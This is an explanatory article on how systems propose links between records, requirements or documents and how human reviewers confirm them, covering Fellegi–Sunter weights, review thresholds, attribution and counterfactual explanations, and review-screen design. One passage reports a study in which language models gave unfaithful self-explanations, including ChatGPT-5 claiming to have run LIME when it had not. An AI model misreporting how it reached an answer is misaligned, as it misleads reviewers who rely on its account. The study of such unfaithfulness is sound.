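# Showing people why a system linked two things and asking them to confirm it

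## How a system proposes a link and when it asks a person

Databases, document stores and logs contain many related items whose connection isn't recorded. Software can look for these connections by comparing items, scoring how well they match and proposing the pairs with high scores. Some organisations let the software act on its scores, while others show a person the proposed pair and a reason for it, then wait for them to confirm or reject it.

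Suppose a hospital has a file on an M. Keller, born on 4 March 1961, and a clinic across town has one on a Maria Keller with the same birth date but a different postcode. The files may belong to one woman who moved house, or to two women. Wrongly combining them would put a stranger's allergies in a patient's record, while wrongly keeping them apart would leave a doctor without part of the patient's history.

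Software teams face the same kind of question with their own documents. For example, a team has a requirement that the program lock an account after five wrong passwords, and one of its several hundred tests enters a wrong password five times. Traceability is the engineers' term for recording which test covers which requirement. They need it when a requirement changes, to know which tests to run again.

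A firm that answers security questionnaires under several laws and standards repeatedly gets similar questions. *The Amplifier Effect* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes two EU-funded platforms that link such questions so that one answer can be used for both. In its worked example, "Does the cybersecurity risk assessment cover known vulnerabilities?", from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, shares an answer with "Is technical vulnerability management implemented?", from ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. People wrote some of the links in these platforms, and an AI service suggested others.

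A *candidate link* is a connection between two items that a system has proposed and nobody has yet confirmed or rejected. The *reviewer* is the end-user whom the system asks to confirm or reject it, such as a records clerk, a test engineer, or the one person in a small firm who handles compliance. The *rationale* is what the system presents as its reasons for the link. The *evidence* is the underlying material from which a reviewer could judge the link without the system's verdict. For the Keller files, the rationale is the on-screen line "same surname, same birth date", and the evidence is the files themselves, including the old addresses, the next of kin, and the 1994 operation that appears in only one file.

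*Precision* is the share of links in a list that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all correct links that the list contains. (Medical papers call them positive predictive value and sensitivity.) It is easy to score high on one by accepting a low score on the other. *TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) uses a small collection from healthcare software, with 30 use cases, which describe what a user does with the program, and 63 test cases. Of the 1,890 possible pairs, 63 are true links. A program that linked every pair would score 100% on recall and about 3% on precision.

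### Facts and purposes

Better information could settle whether the two Keller files describe one woman, even if nobody at the hospital knows the answer. Kabudula, Clark and colleagues had such information for rural South Africa in *The promise of record linkage for assessing the uptake of health services* (2014). They compared fingerprints from a population survey with fingerprints from a local health centre and found 623 pairs in which both records belonged to the same person. They then used these pairs to check the accuracy of a linkage program that had only details such as names, birth dates and villages.

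Other links have no such fact behind them. *Message Correlation for Conversation Reconstruction in Service Interaction Logs* (Motahari Nezhad, Saint-Paul and colleagues, 2007) examines how to work out which messages between business systems (orders, invoices, payment notices) belong to the same conversation. The useful grouping depends on what an analyst is studying. An analyst who studies how suppliers accept orders needs each request paired with its reply. A study of order processing needs the quotation, order and payment in one group, and a study of procurement as a whole needs the shipment there too. The paper concludes that there is no right or wrong way to correlate messages. In one of its toy logs, each of six messages has a customer number and an order number. The second and fourth messages belong together if messages are grouped by customer, but not if they are grouped by customer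 and order, and nothing in the log favours either grouping. The program therefore proposes candidate rules, computes statistics on the groups each rule would produce, and leaves the choice to the user.

Requirements and compliance questions fall in between. Anyone can check whether a test enters five wrong passwords, but whether it *covers* the requirement depends on what the team means by covering, such as whether the test must also check that the account stays locked overnight. The compliance pair is even less clear-cut, because a firm that lists every known vulnerability in its risk assessment but patches none of them would truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the second. The word "related" on a screen doesn't specify which relation the link stands for, and until someone specifies it, nobody can mark a reviewer's answer right or wrong.

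### The Fellegi–Sunter model

The standard method for links that are matters of fact dates from 1969, when Fellegi and Sunter's *Theory for Record Linkage* gave a theoretical basis to the kind of scoring that Newcombe and others had already tried on vital records. The method is still in use. For example, the Arizona Department of Health Services' *IWeb Administrator Guide* gives the method's formulas for the state's immunisation registry.

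The program first compares two records field by field and notes where the values agree. It then needs two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the values agree when the records belong to one person. It is below 1 because people move, marry and make typing errors. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to an open-source linkage library, treats *m* largely as a measure of data quality. The second, *u*, is the chance that the values agree by coincidence when the records belong to different people. For sex, *u* is about one half. For date of birth, it is around one in 10,000 if the ages in the file are spread evenly over about thirty years.

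Dividing *m* by *u* gives the factor by which an agreement multiplies the odds that the records belong together. The logarithm of that factor is the *match weight*, the amount, in bits, by which one compared field raises or lowers those odds:

- if the field agrees, weight = log₂(m / u)
- if the field disagrees, weight = log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u))

Each added bit of weight doubles the odds that two records match. A disagreement normally has a negative weight, and a missing value has zero weight. Agreement on a rare surname adds more weight than agreement on a common one because *u*, the chance that two different people share the value, is smaller.

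The program adds up the weights. This is valid only if the fields are independent within both the matching pairs and the non-matching pairs, and real data violate this condition fairly often. Twins, for example, share a surname, a birth date and an address for a single reason, but the sum counts that reason three times. Fellegi and Sunter believed the method would still work well despite such violations if the files held enough identifying information, but they offered no proof.

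The system then compares each pair's total with two thresholds. A pair above the upper threshold is a link, and a pair below the lower one is a non-link. Pairs in between fall in the *review band*. They are "possible links", and a person has to settle them. Suppose an organisation limits the share of non-matching pairs it will link by mistake and the share of matching pairs it will reject by mistake. The 1969 theorem shows that, among all rules that keep to those two limits, ordering pairs by weight and cutting the order at two points leaves the fewest undecided. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) restates this as minimising the area of clerical review for those error rates. *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) adds that when files have missing values, the right thresholds change with the pattern of what is missing.

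Fellegi and Sunter wrote that possible links call for "expensive manual linkage operations" and that a process that yields many of them is "of doubtful utility". Their theorem includes the person only as a cost to keep down, and it doesn't depend on whether she decides correctly.

The theorem also doesn't account for how common matches are. Each error limit is a share of either all matching pairs or all non-matching pairs, so the proof doesn't depend on the sizes of those groups. Calculating the probability that a particular pair matches does require their relative sizes, so Splink starts the sum with the *prior odds*, the odds that two records match before any fields are compared, also expressed in bits. If the total is M, the probability of a match is 2^M / (1 + 2^M). A total of 0 bits means a probability of 0.5, and a total of 7 bits means about 0.99.

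### A worked pair

This example uses invented numbers for the Keller pair. Before any comparison, the chance that a pair matches is 1 in 10,000. The postcode has an *m* of only 0.80 because people move.

| Item | Result | m | u | Factor on the odds | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 in 10,000 | | | 1/9,999 | −13.3 |
| Surname | agrees | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.5 |
| Birth date | agrees | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.9 |
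| Postcode | disagrees | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.20/0.99 | −2.3 |
| Total | | | | 1.73 | +0.8 |

Odds of 1.73 to 1 are a probability of about 0.63.

The probability is only 63%, even though the surname and birthday agree, because true matches are rare among the pairs compared. Among 100 million pairs, 10,000 are true matches, and 1,710 of these would show exactly this pattern (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.20). About ten in a million of the remaining 99.99 million pairs would also show it, which adds 990. So 1,710 of the 2,700 pairs with this pattern are true matches.

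Suppose the hospital links files automatically above a probability of 0.99 and rejects links automatically below 0.05. The Keller pair falls between these thresholds, so the system sends it to a clerk, perhaps with the column of weights as the rationale. If the postcodes had agreed, the probability would have been 0.999 and the system would have merged the files without review. With a prior of one in a million, as there might be in a national register, the probability would have been 0.017 and the system would have rejected the link, also without review.

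Some products show a score that leaves out the prior. MDMbox, a patient-matching product, converts the sum of the weights alone into a score between 0 and 1. Its documentation, Health Samurai's *Mathematical details*, warns users to treat this as a ranking score and not as a measured probability. The Keller pair would score 0.9999, and a clerk who had not read the warning would have little reason to open the files.

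A model that includes a prior can still give inaccurate probabilities. In *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review*, Lam, Imaz Blanco and colleagues (2026) ran Splink on 50,000 person records whose true identities they knew, and sorted the 478,307 candidate pairs into ten bands by the model's match probability. In a band where the probability averaged 0.02, 71% of the pairs were true matches, and in another where it averaged 0.71, 89% were. These results come from one dataset and one set of comparisons, and Lam and colleagues use the probabilities only to rank and group pairs. But the hospital's lower cut-off of 0.05 would have discarded most of the 0.02 band, which contained nearly 38,000 true matches.

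### What reaches the reviewer

SantéMPI, an open-source patient index used in several low- and middle-income countries, follows the 1969 scheme closely. *Optimizing Patient Record Linkage in a Master Patient Index Using Machine Learning* (Nelson, Khanna and colleagues, 2023) describes how it uses two thresholds to decide whether to link a pair automatically, present it for human review or never present it. Netwrix's *Correlate Resources*, part of the manual for a product that matches user accounts to their owners, describes a cruder method. An administrator gives each matching rule a "confidence rate". A rule at 100% or more links accounts automatically, while a person must review matches from any rule below 100%. A rule that compares login, surname and first name might get 100%, and a rule that compares only the login 90%. The administrator chooses these percentages according to how much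 they trust each rule, and need not base them on a count of past errors.

Reviewers see only the pairs whose fields conflict, and in the middle of the band sent for review, about half of the pairs are true matches. Some records are also hard because they have several plausible partners. Lam and colleagues compute an effective number of plausible partners for each record. Nearly 6,000 of the record entries they grouped this way almost certainly had a match somewhere and had, on average, five plausible partners. A reviewer who is shown one of those five and asked for a yes or no can't see the other four, which are most of what makes the question difficult.

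The review queue holds hard cases if the band is narrow, but widening the band fills the queue mostly with wrong pairs. Nelson and colleagues tuned SantéMPI on synthetic patient files. In their largest test, with 1,000 true matches, the default settings linked nothing automatically. The pairs they proposed for review were all correct, but they missed about a tenth of the true matches. The tuned settings linked 983 matches automatically without error, and lowering the bottom threshold brought the other 17 into the review queue. But only 2.4% of all the pairs above that threshold were correct, so people would have to look through about 40,000 pairs to find those 17 matches. A reviewer who rejected every pair unread would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

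Reviewers can't recover a link that the system never proposed. Pairs are lost early because comparing every record with every other is impractical. In the South African work, 93,507 residents and 10,790 patients made over a billion possible pairs. Programs therefore use *blocking*, which restricts comparison to pairs that already agree on certain fields, such as sex and year of birth. One mistyped year excludes a true pair unless a different blocking rule includes it, so Kabudula and colleagues ran three such rules. The program rejects pairs outside the blocks without comparing them, and Fellegi and Sunter called these "implicit" non-links.

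In the South African study, the best fully automatic run had a recall of 83.6% and a precision of 95.1%. Two people then reviewed the tenth of record pairs nearest the threshold on either side, and a third person decided where they disagreed. Precision rose to 96.9% and recall to 84.3%, which means that of 623 known pairs, the review recovered about four and still missed nearly a hundred. Reviewers can't see from their queue, however carefully they work through it, how many matches are missing or whose they are. Women, non-South Africans and the elderly were less likely to get a correct link, which Kabudula and colleagues attributed to surnames that change and ages that people misreport.

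### Embeddings and language models

Requirements are written as free text, without fields such as surname that a system could match. To compare them, a system can use *embeddings*, which are long lists of numbers that a model produces from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The program measures how close two lists are, and pairs above some cut-off become candidate links. Developers choose the cut-off by trial. For their embedding baselines, Alturayeif and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and kept whichever did best. Texts with similar meanings are also not always the ones that should be linked, since two requirements about passwords may resemble each other more than either resembles its test.

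Many current systems add a language model as a second stage. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for records. A first step that needs little compute retrieves pairs that might match. The model then reads both records as text and judges each pair against a cut-off that the developers choose using examples with known answers. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026), the prompt asks for the single word YES or NO, and the score is the share of probability that the model gives to YES. In *FIRME* (2026), the model Claude Opus 4.6 grades the similarity of names against a written rubric with worked examples. The developers tried cut-offs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 5,610 names that simpler rules had failed to resolve, had two people each check 100 accepted matches at each setting, and chose 0.8. None of these scores can be broken down into an *m* and a *u* for each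 field that a person could inspect.

The evidence is mixed on whether a cut-off that works in one situation will work in another. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that a fixed cut-off of 0.5, chosen without any labelled examples, lowered its linker's F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, by only 1.5 points on average. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, models judged whether a new record belonged to a company's profile, which held either one verified record or sixteen. Their ability to tell true members from near misses hardly changed with the size of the profile, but the threshold at which they accepted a record moved a long way. With a fixed cut-off, the mix of links that reaches a reviewer can therefore shift as the database fills up.

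The wording of the prompt also affects which links a system proposes. Alturayeif and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on documents from a NASA scientific instrument. The documents contained 22 high-level requirements and 53 design elements, with 45 true links among 1,166 possible pairs. In early trials, the researchers asked the model only whether two items were linked, and it linked most pairs. For example, it linked a requirement about loading large amounts of memory in steps to a passage about starting up the software, with the explanation that the start-up supported the function. The prompt hadn't specified a kind of relation, so almost any relation counted. The word "conversation" had the same problem in the message logs.

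The researchers made their question to the model more specific in stages. They first asked for a traceability link, then said which item was the requirement and which the design element, then asked whether the design element fulfils the requirement. Even then, the model accepted a pair because both texts dealt with the same ring buffer, a kind of temporary store. Adding the word "directly" before "fulfils" raised precision from 0.38 to 0.49 and left recall at 0.56.

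The trial was small, using about a fifth of the pairs, with only nine true links among them. The model found five of these with either wording, and the gain in precision amounts to roughly three fewer false links. The runs also date from the first half of 2025, and a current model may need less guidance. The evidence that the model proposes too many links is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how much the new wording helps. The researchers then changed the prompt further, giving the model the role of a traceability expert and telling it that the documents came from an aerospace system. This prompt reached a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.59 on pairs held back for testing. An engineer reviewing the proposed links would have to reject about half of them, and about four in ten of the true links would be missing from the list.

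## How the reasons for a link are produced and whether they are the real ones

Some tools add a rationale to each proposed link, because an engineer who expects half the links to be wrong needs more than a list of scores. The tool may display the calculation behind the score. If the calculation is too complicated to display, a second program can probe the *matcher*, the software that decides whether two items belong together, and report what its decision seems to depend on. Or a language model can write out the reasons for its own answer. *Faithfulness*, how far a rationale reflects what actually produced the system's output, declines roughly from the first method to the third, and a reviewer usually can't tell which method produced a rationale just by reading it.

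### Where the display is the calculation

A Fellegi–Sunter system adds up match weights, so it can display the sum. The page on Splink's *waterfall_chart* explains how the library draws it. The first bar is the prior, each further bar is the weight of one compared field, and the last bar is the total. Drawn this way, the Keller pair looks like this:

```
              bits   -14                         0     +4  probability so far
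Prior        -13.3    ---------------------------          0.0001
Surname       +6.5    +++++++++++++                        0.009
Birth date    +9.9                 ++++++++++++++++++++    0.90
Postcode      -2.3                                 ----    0.63
Total         +0.8                               ==        0.63
```

Each bar begins where the one above it ended. The probabilities in the last column depend on the order of the rows. In this order, birth date raises the pair's probability from 0.009 to 0.90, but if birth date came after the postcode, the rise would be from 0.002 to 0.63. Its weight is 9.9 bits either way, so the bars are a safer guide to what each field contributed.

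In the worked example in Splink's guide to the model, the prior is −6.7 bits. Forename, surname and email address add 4.7, 6.5 and 8.0 bits, while birth date and city subtract 2.0 and 1.1. The total of about 9.5 bits corresponds to a match probability of 0.999. A reviewer can see that the email address is the strongest evidence for this link. If the records belonged to two relatives who share an inbox, the matching address would be weak evidence, and without its 8 bits the probability would be about 0.74.

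The weights can also be written as rules. *Partial match weights* (2023), an introduction to the same model, presents the comparison of first names as conditions: 7.2 bits if the names are identical, 5.9 if their spelling is very similar, and −3.3 otherwise. Splink can add a separate bar for how common the name is. Rules without weights are even easier to display. If a product links two accounts because their logins match, it can show "same login", which is the entire reason for the link.

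These displays are faithful because they show the whole calculation, but they don't correct its mistakes. A chart for twins would have three tall bars and no sign that the bars share one cause. The Keller chart has no bar for the first names or the 1994 operation because the program never compared them. Splink's documentation recommends the chart for spot-checking a model, and advises developers to return to the training step if a pair looks wrong. A clerk can't retrain the model, and she needs the files to decide about a single pair.

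### Probing a matcher from outside

A neural network that reads two records as text produces a score without a weight for each field. *Feature attribution* is one way to explain such a score. It gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed. Barlaug (2021), in *LEMON*, starts from LIME, a widely used attribution method that treats the model as a black box, and applies it to pairs of records in four steps:

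1. The program splits both records into words.
2. It makes between 500 and 3,000 copies of the pair, each with a few randomly chosen words deleted.
3. It runs the matcher on every copy and notes the score.
4. It fits a simple linear model that predicts the score from which words are missing.

The fit minimises Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]², where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the matcher's score for it, g(z) is the linear model's prediction, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as more words are removed. The program keeps only a few words and uses their coefficients as the rationale. If "Belkin" has a coefficient of 0.3, deleting it should lower the score by about 0.3. The rationale approximately describes how the matcher behaves near one pair. LEMON changes the method to deal with three difficulties that arise when the input is a pair of records.

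The effect of a word in one record can depend on the words in the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two offers for a phone case both contain "Belkin" and the matcher scores them 0.9. Deleting the word from either offer lowers the score to 0.6, because the brand now appears in only one of them. Deleting it from both might leave the score at 0.85, but a linear model would add the two separate drops and predict 0.3. LEMON therefore varies one record while it holds the other fixed, then swaps them. The user gets a separate set of attributions for each record.

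Non-matches are hard to explain by deleting words because their scores are often already near zero. Deletions then change almost nothing, so every attribution is also close to zero. One of Barlaug's examples pairs a blue "Pro" phone with a phone whose record contains neither word. LEMON copies "Pro" and "Blue" into the second record, tries several positions, keeps the arrangement with the highest score and uses the increase in score when fitting its explanation. Barlaug calls the result *attribution potential*, meaning how much more a word could have contributed if the other record had matched it. On the screen, a grey bar extends the coloured one by that amount.

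Some pairs also need larger changes than others to move the score. Two records for a song may agree on title, artist and album, so deleting any single word has little effect. LEMON then treats two neighbouring words as one unit, then four, and keeps doubling the unit size until the changes that the explanation points to would move the score across the matcher's cut-off. It checks this by running the matcher on the altered pair.

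To test faithfulness, Barlaug made one to three random changes to each pair and compared the score that the explanation predicted with the matcher's actual score. LEMON's average error was 35% to 51% of the average predicted change, depending on the matcher and on whether the pair was a match. LIME's was 40% to 57%. SHAP, another popular attribution method, often had an error larger than the change it predicted. Even the best of these explanations therefore predict the matcher's behavior only roughly.

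Barlaug also tested the explanations on 100 users of the survey platform Prolific, none of whom had experience with record matching or a background in computer science. Half saw explanations from LIME and half from LEMON. Each user saw one match and one non-match from each of 13 public datasets, and proposed the smallest change to the records that they thought would reverse the matcher's answer. Barlaug then ran the matcher to see whether the change worked. For matches, 54% of the proposals worked with LIME and 63% with LEMON. For non-matches, 15% worked with LIME and 49% with LEMON.

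The large gain for non-matches makes sense, since LIME has almost nothing to display for them. The gain for matches is smaller and uneven. On one set of bibliographic records, users did slightly better with LIME (82%) than with LEMON (79%). On a set of long company descriptions, only 29% of the proposals worked even with LEMON.

These figures measure whether people could predict the matcher's boundary. Users didn't have to judge whether two records really described the same product, so they could get full marks on pairs the matcher had wrongly linked. The figures therefore don't measure whether a rationale helps people catch such errors.

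### The smallest change that flips the answer

The users in that study were looking for a *counterfactual*, a changed version of the pair that the system would decide the other way. A system can also compute counterfactuals itself and show them as the rationale. For the Keller files, the screen might read, "If the postcodes agreed, the system would have linked these files automatically." A reviewer can understand this without knowing about logarithms or regression.

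Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, describe two methods that compute counterfactuals for records. CERTA starts with two records, u and v, and looks for a third record, w, that gets the opposite verdict when the matcher compares it with v. It copies values from w into u, field by field, until the verdict on u and v flips. It repeats this with many third records and calculates two proportions:

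- The *probability of necessity* is the share of flips in which a given field had changed. CERTA uses it to rank the fields by importance.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is how often changing a given set of fields produced a flip. CERTA uses it to choose which counterfactual to display.

Minun looks for the shortest series of edits that reverses the matching decision. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces a word to make one record more like the other. For a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, replacing "D850" with "D750" might turn a non-match into a match. Trying every series of edits would take too long, so Minun uses an approximate search.

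Anyone can test a counterfactual by running the matcher on the changed pair. If the answer flips, the counterfactual is faithful in a narrow sense, but it leaves out everything else the answer depends on. The postcode message, for example, doesn't show that the Keller link depends mainly on the birth date. It also describes a record that doesn't exist. A reviewer who wants to know whether Maria Keller moved house needs her old address, which the message doesn't give.

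### Reasons that a language model writes

Methods that probe a matcher have to run it many times for each pair, which is expensive if the matcher is a large language model. The model can instead write its own reasons in a single answer. Peeters, Steiner and Bizer (2023) tried this with GPT-4 in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*. They first asked it whether two descriptions referred to the same thing, then asked it to list the attributes it had compared, each with a similarity score and an importance between −1 (towards a non-match) and 1 (towards a match).

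One pair consisted of two offers for a Zeus-810 video recorder. The model answered yes, then gave the brand an importance of 0.30, the model name 0.40 and the price 0.20, although the prices differed (773.82 and 676.63). The hard drive got −0.10 because only one offer gave its size.

The list resembles Splink's chart, with a signed number for each field, but the model wrote these numbers after it had answered rather than adding them up to reach its answer. Peeters and colleagues found that the similarity scores correlated strongly with two standard measures of text similarity (0.73 to 0.85), and they checked a sample of the explanations by hand against the decisions. These checks support the list as a description of the two offers, but they don't establish that the price made GPT-4 more likely to answer yes. Removing the price and asking again is one way to test that.

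Teofili and colleagues ran tests of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They used ten datasets, including three synthetic ones they made so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. In a single answer, each model decided whether two records matched, scored the fields or words by importance, and wrote a counterfactual. The researchers tried prompts that only described the task, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or included ten worked examples.

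To test the importance scores, the researchers deleted the 10% of fields or words that the model had ranked highest, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, rerunning the model after each deletion. If the ranking is faithful, F1 should drop sharply after the first few deletions. They measured the area under the curve of F1 against the share deleted, so a smaller area means a more faithful ranking. To test the counterfactuals, they made the proposed changes and counted how often the decision flipped. They then ran the same tests on explanations from LEMON, CERTA and Minun.

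| Test | Models' own reasons | Computed explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.1 |
| Area under the curve, single words (lower is better) | 0.13–0.31 | below 0.1 |
| Counterfactuals that flipped the decision, whole fields | 63–81% | 82–100% |

The tests favour the computed explanations somewhat. LEMON and CERTA find important words by altering the records, which is also how the tests grade explanations. CERTA keeps trying changes until one reverses the model's answer, so its perfect score on counterfactuals follows from its design. But the models' own reasons also included false predictions. Of the field-level changes that a model predicted would reverse its answer, 19% to 37% didn't.

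The models' rankings also depended on the prompt. When it changed, Claude and Llama often ranked the fields for the same pair quite differently, with a rank correlation between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means full agreement. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6. A reviewer would see only one of these rankings and would not know that a differently worded prompt would have produced another.

For 20 pairs per model, the researchers also asked how the model had computed its scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formulas, although several of its answers called the values "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb similar to LIME and said it had not run the full procedure. Llama named a different method from one pair to the next. Teofili and colleagues conclude that none of the models had run a formal explanation algorithm. The models' descriptions of their methods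 are also self-explanations, so even Claude's more modest account remains unconfirmed.

Claude's rankings also scored much worse on pairs it had got wrong than on pairs it had got right. The gap in area was 0.47 with the bare prompt and 0.09 with the worked examples, while the other two models had almost no gap. A rationale might therefore be least faithful where a reviewer most needs it, but the gap is weaker evidence for this than its size suggests. If the model got a pair wrong, deleting the word that caused the error can correct the answer. That raises F1, so a faithful ranking is scored as unfaithful.

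The researchers also built a hybrid, ELLMER, to reduce the cost of computed explanations. It collects the fields or words that appear most often in the model's own reasons under the three prompts, treats them as guesses, and uses LEMON, CERTA or Minun to test only those. ELLMER came close to the full methods in quality and used at most about a tenth as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

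Another 2026 study, *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues), graded free-text reasons for links between software documents. It used nine goals of the Rust programming language project and 80,642 chat messages between the project's developers. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to find the five messages most relevant to each goal, or to the web page that tracks work on it, and explain each choice. People judged 53% to 91% of the proposed links valid, depending on the model, the prompt and the type of link.

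They then graded the explanation of each valid link from 1 to 5 for correctness and for how well the linked texts supported it. The averages ranged from 3.94 to 4.35. A second author independently reviewed a random tenth of the cases, with substantial agreement.

These are good marks, but they cover only explanations for links that people had already accepted. Between 9% and 47% of the proposed links were wrong, and the study has no grades for their explanations. A reviewer doesn't yet know which links are valid, so they can't assume that a convincing explanation comes with a valid link. In the pilot study, links that looked plausible often had to be checked against the surrounding discussion and Rust's documentation. The grades also don't measure faithfulness, because the graders compared the explanations with the documents, not with the model's behaviour.

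### Why a reviewer needs both faithful reasons and evidence

A rationale can accurately reflect how the system made a link and still give a reviewer no basis for judging it. Splink has a setting that removes the sensitive data from a waterfall chart and leaves only the match weights. With this setting, the clerk would see +6.5 for the surname, +9.9 for the birth date and −2.3 for the postcode, but no names, dates or addresses. The chart would reflect the calculation exactly, but she couldn't tell from it whether the files describe the same woman.

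The reverse can happen with a language model's explanation. In an example from Dąbrowski and colleagues, the goal is to stabilise the Rust features that the Linux kernel needs. A developer's message reports that the remaining compiler changes are in and that Rust-for-Linux now builds on "nightly". The explanation cites this as progress towards the goal, and a reviewer can read both texts and agree. But the model might have picked the message only because both texts contain "Rust-for-Linux", and the explanation would look the same. The reviewer might also notice that the explanation doesn't mention that nightly is Rust's experimental build. Nightly accepts unstable features, so a successful build there doesn't show that the features are stable.

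When a reviewer is deciding on a single link, the evidence matters more than whether the explanation is faithful, because she can confirm the link for good reasons even if the system proposed it for bad ones. Faithfulness matters for later links. A model that matches on a shared name will keep proposing messages that contain the name, and a reviewer who knows this can watch for it or report it. If the stated reasons are invented, she may never notice the pattern. Teofili and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation of a wrong decision is useful because it can show why the model went wrong.

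A faithful rationale also shows the reviewer which evidence the system has already used. If the clerk rereads the surname and birth date in the Keller files, she mostly repeats the program's comparison. The program didn't use the next of kin or the 1994 operation in its score, so checking them can give her new evidence.

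## What the confirmation screen shows

Whether a clerk checks the next of kin depends partly on how easily she can reach it. If the names are one click away, she may well compare them, but if they are in another program with its own password, she may decide without them. A confirmation screen for the Keller pair might look like this:

```
Do these two records describe the same person?

               Hospital          Clinic
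First name     M.                Maria            compatible
Surname        Keller            Keller           same
Birth date     4 March 1961      4 March 1961     same
Postcode       20357             22083            DIFFERENT
Next of kin    [open]            [open]
Operations     [open]            [open]

Match probability   0.63
Proposed because    same surname, same birth date

[Same person]  [Different people]  [Unsure]  [Ask for more]
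```

Every part of this screen can prevent some errors, and most parts can also cause some.

### The two items and their context

With the records side by side, the clerk can compare them field by field without having to remember one while she reads the other. But the layout draws her attention to the rows the designer chose, which are often the fields the program has already compared. If the Keller screen stopped after the postcode, the first name would be the only evidence on it that the program hadn't used.

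Maro, Steghöfer and colleagues (2018), in *Vetting automatically generated trace links*, interviewed ten practitioners about what people need to know when they check proposed links between software documents. The interviews pointed to three sources of information:

- the linked items themselves
- the *traceability information model*, in which a team lays down which kinds of item it links and by which relation
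- the algorithm that proposed the link

In the password example, the text of the test shows whether it enters five wrong passwords. The information model shows that a link here means "this test covers this requirement", so the reviewer won't confirm a pair just because both items are about passwords. The algorithm's output shows why the pair is on her list.

Maro and colleagues then built a prototype that presented this information and ran a controlled experiment with 33 participants. Participants found the content of the linked items more useful than information about the items' context. A crowded screen should therefore show the full text of both items first. If a list shows only titles, such as "Account lockout" and "Wrong password test", the reviewer has to guess what the test does. But context still matters for some links, as it did for the chat messages in the Rust study.

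How much context a reviewer needs also depends on what she already knows. *User validation in ontology alignment* (Li, Dragisic and colleagues, 2019) examines this for people who match terms between two *ontologies*, formal vocabularies that define terms and the relations between them. A reviewer who knows the subject can judge whether two terms mean the same thing, and Li and colleagues think a lack of this knowledge is probably the main source of errors. A reviewer who knows formal modelling can tell whether a link contradicts other statements in the two vocabularies. She also has to know the tool well enough to read its display correctly.

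Few reviewers have all of this knowledge. Li and colleagues surveyed 24 users of matching systems and found that 46% were only knowledge engineers and 21% were neither engineers nor experts in the subject, so about two thirds lacked the subject knowledge that the researchers consider most important. These proportions are rough because the survey was small and open to anyone. Li and colleagues recommend giving reviewers who lack subject knowledge detailed context. They cite an earlier study in which non-experts with enough context did nearly as well as experts, though they expect this to vary with the subject.

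More context also gives reviewers more to read. Li and colleagues estimate that working memory holds about three items, give or take one, and advise designers to let reviewers open details when they need them. *VOWLMap* (Guerreiro, Faria and Pesquita, 2021) describes a tool that works this way. It shows the two terms in a graph with their immediate neighbours, and the reviewer can widen the view to terms up to three steps away. A side panel gives definitions, synonyms and a Wikipedia link for each term.

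### Marked and masked differences

Marks such as "DIFFERENT" help a reviewer notice discrepancies, such as one wrong digit in a long number. Hye-Chung Kum, Eric Ragan and their colleagues replaced the data with marks so that people could link records without reading more personal information than necessary. Their interface hides the characters of each value and shows symbols for how the two values differ. Clicking a field reveals the differing characters, and clicking again reveals the rest.

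Here is an invented pair in that style:

```
               Masked          First click     Second click
First name     *@**            *e**            Lena
               *&**            *i**            Lina

Surname        same            Brandt
                               Brandt

Birth date     @@/&&/****      03/07/****      03/07/1992
               &&/@@/****      07/03/****      07/03/1992
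```

An asterisk hides a character that agrees, while @ and & stand for characters that differ. In the birth date, the two symbols change places, so the reviewer can tell that someone swapped the day and the month, a common data-entry error, without seeing the date itself. In the first name, the mask shows that one letter differs, which looks like a typing mistake, but the full names could belong to two sisters. If the reviewer relies on the mask alone, she may wrongly link their records. The word "same" beside the surname can also mislead her if the surname is common, so the interface shows separately how common each name is.

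*Balancing Privacy and Information Disclosure in Interactive Record Linkage with Visual Masking* (Ragan, Kum and colleagues, 2018) reports the group's first experiment, which compared displays that revealed different amounts of data. The 104 participants worked on difficult pairs, including twins, fathers and sons with the same name, and people who had changed their surname, as described in *An effective privacy enhanced interface to support record linkage decisions* (Kum, Ilangovan and colleagues). People who saw everything got 84.1% right. Those who saw about 30% of the data did about as well and took about as long. With every character hidden, accuracy was 74.5%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the marks alone carried a good deal of information.

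However, the marks didn't improve decisions when people could see all the data. According to Vital Record's *Behind the Mask*, an account from the researchers' university, accuracy was 85% both with the plain records and with the same records marked up. The experiment therefore supports using marks in place of hidden data, but it gives no reason to expect that adding them to a fully visible pair will make a reviewer more accurate.

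In 2019 Kum, Ragan and colleagues tested the version that lets people choose what to reveal, in *Enhancing Privacy through an Interactive On-demand Incremental Information Disclosure Interface*. They analysed the answers of 120 people, most of them students, who each judged 36 pairs. One group saw all the data. The other four began with masked records and could click to reveal more: one had no further restrictions, another also had a meter showing how much they had revealed, and two had the meter and a cap, which was high for one group and low for the other.

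The meter shows a privacy-risk score. Li, D'Souza and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Transparent and Accountable Use of Data*, give the formula. For each displayed record, the program adds up the share of characters visible in each field and divides the sum by k, the number of people in the data who could still fit what is visible:

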